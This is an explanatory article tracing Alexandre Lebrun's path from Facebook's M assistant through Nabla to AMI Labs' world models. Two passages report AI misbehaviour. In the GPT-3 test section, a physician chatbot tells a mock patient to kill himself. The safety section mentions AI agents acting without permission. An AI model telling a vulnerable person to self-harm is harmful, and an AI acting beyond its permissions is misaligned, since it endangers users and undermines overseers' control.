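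In May, LeCun said in *This Is Facebook's Plan to Create Computers That Talk Like Humans* (Vanian, 2017) that assistants performed badly once a conversation went off script and that computers were years away from fully understanding conversation. He thought a personalized assistant that knew a user's interests and was "not annoying to talk to" could come sooner. So he thought human-level intelligence was necessary only for an assistant that could do everything M's trainers did and more.

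In both interviews he used the same example to explain what was missing. If a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too small, a person knows at once that "it" means the suitcase, but if "it" is too large, "it" means the trophy. The grammar is identical, so a program needs to know something about objects and containers to tell the two cases apart. In a 2016 contest with 60 sentences of this kind, the best program scored 58%, compared with 90% for people and 44% for random guessing.

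LeCun traced the problem to predicting what will happen next, an ability he called "one essential piece" of AI that nobody knew how to build. The difficulty was mathematical, because a situation can usually continue in many ways and a program has to learn from seeing only one of them. The Concierge chats contain a small version of this problem, since several replies would have suited the user who wanted brunch but the transcript recorded only one. A Memory Network can handle that by giving every reply on its list a probability, but there is no such list of everything that might happen next in a room.

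LeCun held this view before M had produced any results. In August 2015, the month M launched, he told Popular Science that even the best AI systems lacked common sense. Someone who hears that a person picked up a bottle and left the room, he said, knows that the bottle has gone too, and probably that the person stood up and walked through a door. He thought people learned such things by observation, without labels or rewards, and he called this kind of learning the biggest barrier for machines.

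## Which of Lebrun's later views go back to Facebook?

Lebrun was still using M as an example six years after he left Facebook. The French consultancy Thiga summarized a talk he gave in *My journey building 3 AI-first companies*, dated June 2024. The summary recommends combining AI with human work and cites M as an example. It also advises founders to find the right problem, but the example for that is Nabla, Lebrun's medical company. The wording is Thiga's, though it largely agrees with what Lebrun has written himself.

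Lebrun has attributed only a few of his later views to M or FAIR. Others are consistent with what happened at Facebook, but he has not linked them to it, and several come from medicine.

### What Lebrun credits to M and FAIR

Lebrun's preference for narrow products has the clearest link to Facebook. In 2022, he called M a "semi-failure" and blamed mostly "the very broad range of M's perimeter". He wrote that it was hard to be good in so many domains with only a loose definition of success. Engineers call that definition the objective function, a number they train a model to raise or lower. It is hard to think of one number that would score a flower order, a dispute with a cable company and a drawing of somebody's brother.

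When Lebrun left Facebook in 2018, he therefore looked for an industry where he could build "a new 'M' with a narrower domain". He considered transport but chose healthcare. Nabla's main product now listens to medical consultations and drafts the doctor's notes, a task with a much clearer definition of success.

He gave founders similar advice in an interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator. According to a machine-written summary, Summify's *What Big Tech Missed And How Startups Can Still Win*, he told them to pick a very narrow problem and regretted once building a chatbot that did "everything for everyone". The summary doesn't identify the chatbot. The description fits M, but he was explaining what a small team can manage, and that context would suit his first company, VirtuOz, better.

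Lebrun already believed in combining people and AI before M. He recalled that in 2002 he had expected bots to replace most customer-service staff within five years. By 2015 he had concluded that software should help people with difficult tasks, and M gave him a chance to build such software. Thiga's summary presents M as an example of this belief.

In 2015, Lebrun wanted software both to help the trainers and to take over much of their work, but in 2022 he wrote only about helping them.

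What M did teach him, he wrote, was how hard it is to design the interface between the software and the person. Some assistants merely bother people, and his example was Clippy, the paperclip that used to interrupt users of Microsoft Office. The difficulty is partly arithmetic:

time saved per draft = time to write it yourself − time to read the draft − average time spent correcting it

Suppose a doctor needs five minutes to write a note and one minute to read a draft. The software saves two minutes if corrections take two minutes on average, and no time if they take four.

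Lebrun attributed his return to business to his time at FAIR. He told Pear Healthcare Playbook's *Lessons from Alexandre Lebrun, CEO and Co-Founder of Nabla* that the laboratory's research was incredible but lacked a real-world application. He also recalled working there on Tamagobot, an early chatbot that learned from a huge amount of data rather than following hand-written decision trees.

Lebrun says he learned ambition from Zuckerberg. In the Y Combinator interview, he recalled proposing to hire 100 people to label data, and Zuckerberg telling him to hire 10,000. In 2022 he had said that he asked for "a few hundred concierges" for M and got approval in 25 minutes. These accounts may describe separate requests or the same one. M had a staff of a few dozen at launch.

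### From trainers to clinicians

Nabla kept M's basic arrangement, in which software writes a draft and a person checks it. M's trainers, who worked for Facebook, knew only what the user had typed, whereas the clinician who checks Nabla's draft was in the room and heard the whole conversation. According to the notes for an episode of the Digital Thoughts Podcast, Lebrun discussed why Nabla tries to augment clinicians and not replace them.

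Lebrun rejected an arrangement much closer to M. He told Pear Healthcare Playbook that earlier products sent the software's draft to a remote scribe abroad for editing, a process that took several hours. Those scribes did much the same job as M's trainers, though Lebrun didn't mention M. He objected to the delay, because doctors want to finish the file during the consultation and hate reopening it after dinner.

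His choice also avoids the staffing problem that kept M small. The amount of checking still grows with the number of consultations, but every new clinician who uses Nabla is also a new reviewer, whom Nabla doesn't pay. Clinicians accept this work because they would otherwise write the whole note, which Lebrun estimates takes four or five minutes for a ten-minute consultation.

An error in a medical note is more serious than a wrongly booked flight because it can mislead the next doctor who reads the note. Lebrun thinks producing a nice note is the easy 80% of the problem, and the hard part is getting details such as the diagnosis and billing codes right every time. The clinician is better placed than a trainer to notice an error, but may be tired, and people tend to check less carefully when software is usually right. Lebrun has made a related point about companies, which may release a medical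 product too early because it usually works. Nabla's *AMI Raises $1.03B to Build World Models* (2026) cites research in the journal NEJM AI that found shorter documentation time and less mental load among Nabla's users. These results don't measure how many errors clinicians miss.

It is less clear whether clinicians' corrections train Nabla's system, as the trainers' corrections did at Facebook. Nabla writes that it continuously receives and uses feedback from doctors and nurses, but doesn't say whether corrected notes become training data. Lebrun favors training on human judgments. In the Pear interview, he explained fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, using the example of a person choosing the better of two ChatGPT answers. OpenAI then uses many such choices to change the model's behavior. M's log contained the same kind of comparison whenever a trainer replaced a draft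 with a better reply, though Lebrun didn't point this out.

At Facebook, Lebrun had recorded every step M's trainers took, but he could not do the same in medicine. On 8 April 2021 Nabla opened a digital clinic for women, and hundreds of patients signed up. That evening, Lebrun wrote, he had no idea what any of them had wanted, because medical privacy kept all non-medical staff away from the conversations.

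Lebrun did not leave Facebook with a settled view on how much data matters. The full title of a June 2023 podcast episode with him, 20VC's *Why No Models Today Will Be Used in a Year* (2023), describes proprietary data as "Less Important Than Ever". According to the introduction to the undated Pear interview, he explains there why it is "more important than ever". He may have changed his mind, or the two statements may be about different uses of data. A start-up no longer needs its own data to build a language model, but may need it to make one reliable for doctors.

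### The GPT-3 test

Lebrun's strictest views on errors come from Nabla's work. After OpenAI released the large language model GPT-3 in 2020, Nabla tried it on medical tasks, and in one experiment built a chatbot that acted as a physician. Lebrun told Pear Healthcare Playbook that the chatbot was very credible at first, but about five minutes into a test conversation it told the mock patient, "you should kill yourself".

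Lebrun told this anecdote some years later. He didn't say how many conversations Nabla ran or what the test patient had written just before, so his account shows that GPT-3 could fail this way but not how often. He thought the frequency hardly mattered, and that even one such reply in a million would be unacceptable. GPT-3 is long obsolete, so its failure is poor evidence about the models of 2026.

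Lebrun concluded that language models suited marketing but were too dangerous to put in front of patients unchecked. He still recommended that medical start-ups fine-tune existing models with their own data. In one interview, he said of ordinary mistakes that a medical product could not be wrong 1% of the time, or even 0.1%. A doctor with 20 consultations a day would see an error about once a week at 1% and once every ten weeks at 0.1%.

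These limits are hard to defend as general rules. Doctors make mistakes too, so a useful standard would compare the software's error rate with theirs and count a misspelled street name differently from a wrong dose. Lebrun's limits make more sense for a chatbot that talks to patients without supervision, because nobody catches its errors and they add up. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, about 2% of 20-reply conversations contain an error. FAIR's restaurant experiments showed the same effect in 2016, but Lebrun has not linked them to his views on medicine.

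Working in medicine also taught Lebrun to ask first who will pay. A healthcare company has to satisfy the patient, the provider and the insurer or other payer, which he compared to solving three math problems at once. This question never came up during M's test because Facebook paid for everything. He also concluded from talking to hundreds of doctors that diagnosis is the easy part of their job, and that AI could help more with treatment and follow-up.

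### The case for world models

In December 2025, Nabla (2025) announced that Lebrun would become chief executive of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), the company LeCun had just founded. He would stay at Nabla as chairman and chief AI scientist. According to *Who’s behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ startup*, a big reason he took the job was the prospect of using AMI's technology in healthcare. "Healthcare is my baby, and we know what problems we cannot solve today," he said in Forbes' *Why Yann LeCun’s Hot New AI Startup Is Targeting Healthcare* (2026).

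AMI builds world models, learned models that predict how a situation will change, including as a result of an action. Martial Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2026) that picking up a coffee mug, for example, involves the geometry of the scene, the movement of the hand and its contact with the cup. Given a camera image and a proposed movement, a world model might predict that the mug will tip over. The robot can then try a different movement in the model before it touches anything.

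AMI's researchers mostly use a design called JEPA, short for joint embedding predictive architecture. One network, the encoder, turns each image into a list of numbers that describes the situation. A second network, the predictor, takes that list and an action and produces the list it expects next:

predicted next state = predictor(encoder(current image), action)

Training compares this prediction with the encoder's list for the image that actually followed, and adjusts the networks to reduce the difference. The model doesn't have to predict the image itself, so it can ignore details such as reflections on the mug. But if the encoder gave every image the same list, the predictions would always be correct but useless. Researchers prevent this in several ways, for example by also training the encoder to produce lists that preserve more information about the images.

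In Nabla's announcement, Lebrun argued that in medicine "reliability, determinism, and simulation matter as much as linguistic intelligence". A language model asked about a higher dose of a blood-pressure drug produces likely text. A medical world model would instead predict the patient's blood pressure at each possible dose, so a doctor could compare the outcomes and later check the predictions. In July 2026 he compared today's medical AI to a doctor without practical training, according to *AMI Labs CEO Alexandre LeBrun avoids terms like AGI and superintelligence* (2026).

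Lebrun doesn't expect world models to replace language models. According to Summify, he thinks language models are very good at problems made of discrete symbols, including mathematics and programming, and expects world models to do better on noisy data from the physical world and on long-term plans. LeCun agrees that language models handle symbols well, but his emphasis is different. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reported from a Paris conference that LeCun argues language models will not lead to real intelligence.

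Parts of Lebrun's argument are weak. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, which makes it easier to audit but not more accurate, since it can recommend the same wrong dose every time. Medical simulation also needs data about what treatments cause, which are hard to get from patient records. Doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so a model trained only on records might predict that strong drugs make people sicker. Nobody can test predictions by trying out doses on patients as freely as a robot can test its own by moving its arm.

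Lebrun probably first encountered the idea behind world models at Facebook, where he and LeCun worked together on M. LeCun was already arguing in 2015 that machines lacked common sense and should acquire it by observation. But Lebrun's stated reasons for favoring world models are medical errors and clumsy robots. He has not cited M's failure as a reason, and it would not be a good one, since M's software failed at many tasks, such as writing a song, that don't require a model of the physical world.

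### The evidence from 2026

Part of the case for world models is that language models make things up. In its 2025 announcement, Nabla listed hallucinations among language models' "structural constraints". But how often a model gives a wrong answer depends both on how many questions it can answer correctly and on how often it answers the rest instead of responding "I don't know".

The share of all answers that are wrong is:

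wrong answers = (1 − share answered correctly) × guessing rate

If a model guesses on half of the questions it can't answer correctly, it has to answer 98% of all questions correctly to keep wrong answers down to 1%, the looser of Lebrun's limits. If it guesses on only 5% of them, it has to answer 80% of all questions correctly to meet that limit and 98% to meet the stricter one of 0.1%.

The case for a different kind of AI therefore depends partly on how far developers can reduce guessing in language models. But less guessing alone would not make a model useful in a clinic, because a model that often declines to answer may leave the doctor without help.

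Lebrun also thinks language models handle new situations badly, but a 2026 test gives some evidence against that. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, where it has to work out the goal and how the environment responds to its actions. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when the software around it preserved its reasoning between requests. So a system built on a language model can form a working model of a new environment and plan with it. But these environments are far simpler than a hospital ward or a kitchen, and the test doesn't refute Lebrun's argument about noisy physical data.

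Some industry leaders claim much more than the test shows. After the release of Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." If they are right, AMI is working on a problem that language models have already solved. But AGI Society pointed out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and such a general claim doesn't establish how often a system would get a patient's dose wrong.

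AMI had no product in July 2026, but its researchers have begun to publish results. In October, The French Tech Journal's *The AMI Labs Observatory* described H-JEPA, which stacks several world models. The upper levels predict further ahead and set intermediate goals for the levels below. With three levels, the success rate for steering a simulated robot through a maze rose from 18% to 73%. A second project, RoboJEPA, trained models for several kinds of robot, using up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It found that planning improved predictably with more computing power.

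These are real advances in planning, but a system that fails in a quarter of mazes is far from meeting Lebrun's standard for medicine. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported in June that preprints from LeCun's circle showed current world models to be brittle. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d’un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) describes a later, more direct comparison of the two approaches, in which LeCun and the researcher Randall Balestriero found that a small, well-trained model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. This supports the idea that size alone is not enough, but AMI has yet to publish a clinical result that would show whether a better picture of the world leads to fewer medical errors.

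### Safety, human control and regulation

Lebrun's public comments on safety are mostly about medical mistakes and robots. He thinks robots are often unsafe around people because they follow fixed routines. He avoids the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" because he sees no useful definition of either. He has said little publicly about whether he thinks advanced AI could escape human control. LeCun has said a great deal on that subject. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he has "zero concerns" about recent incidents of AI agents acting without permission. Lebrun's decision to run LeCun's company isn't evidence that he agrees.

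The title of the 2023 podcast episode calls European AI rules "a Disaster", and 20VC's notes list the harm to European AI companies as a topic. The title may be the host's wording, and the notes don't include Lebrun's argument. He is evidently willing to work within medical regulation, since Nabla plans to use AMI's models to build AI agents that the US Food and Drug Administration could certify.

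Those plans would change the clinician's role. In the 2025 announcement Lebrun spoke of "safe, autonomous systems", while Nabla promised "strong human oversight" in its 2026 post. These aims are compatible if the software carries out routine steps by itself and a clinician approves the important ones. Lebrun told Pear that AI assistants should help carry out treatment but not make the core medical decisions. He has not specified which steps a clinician would still have to approve.
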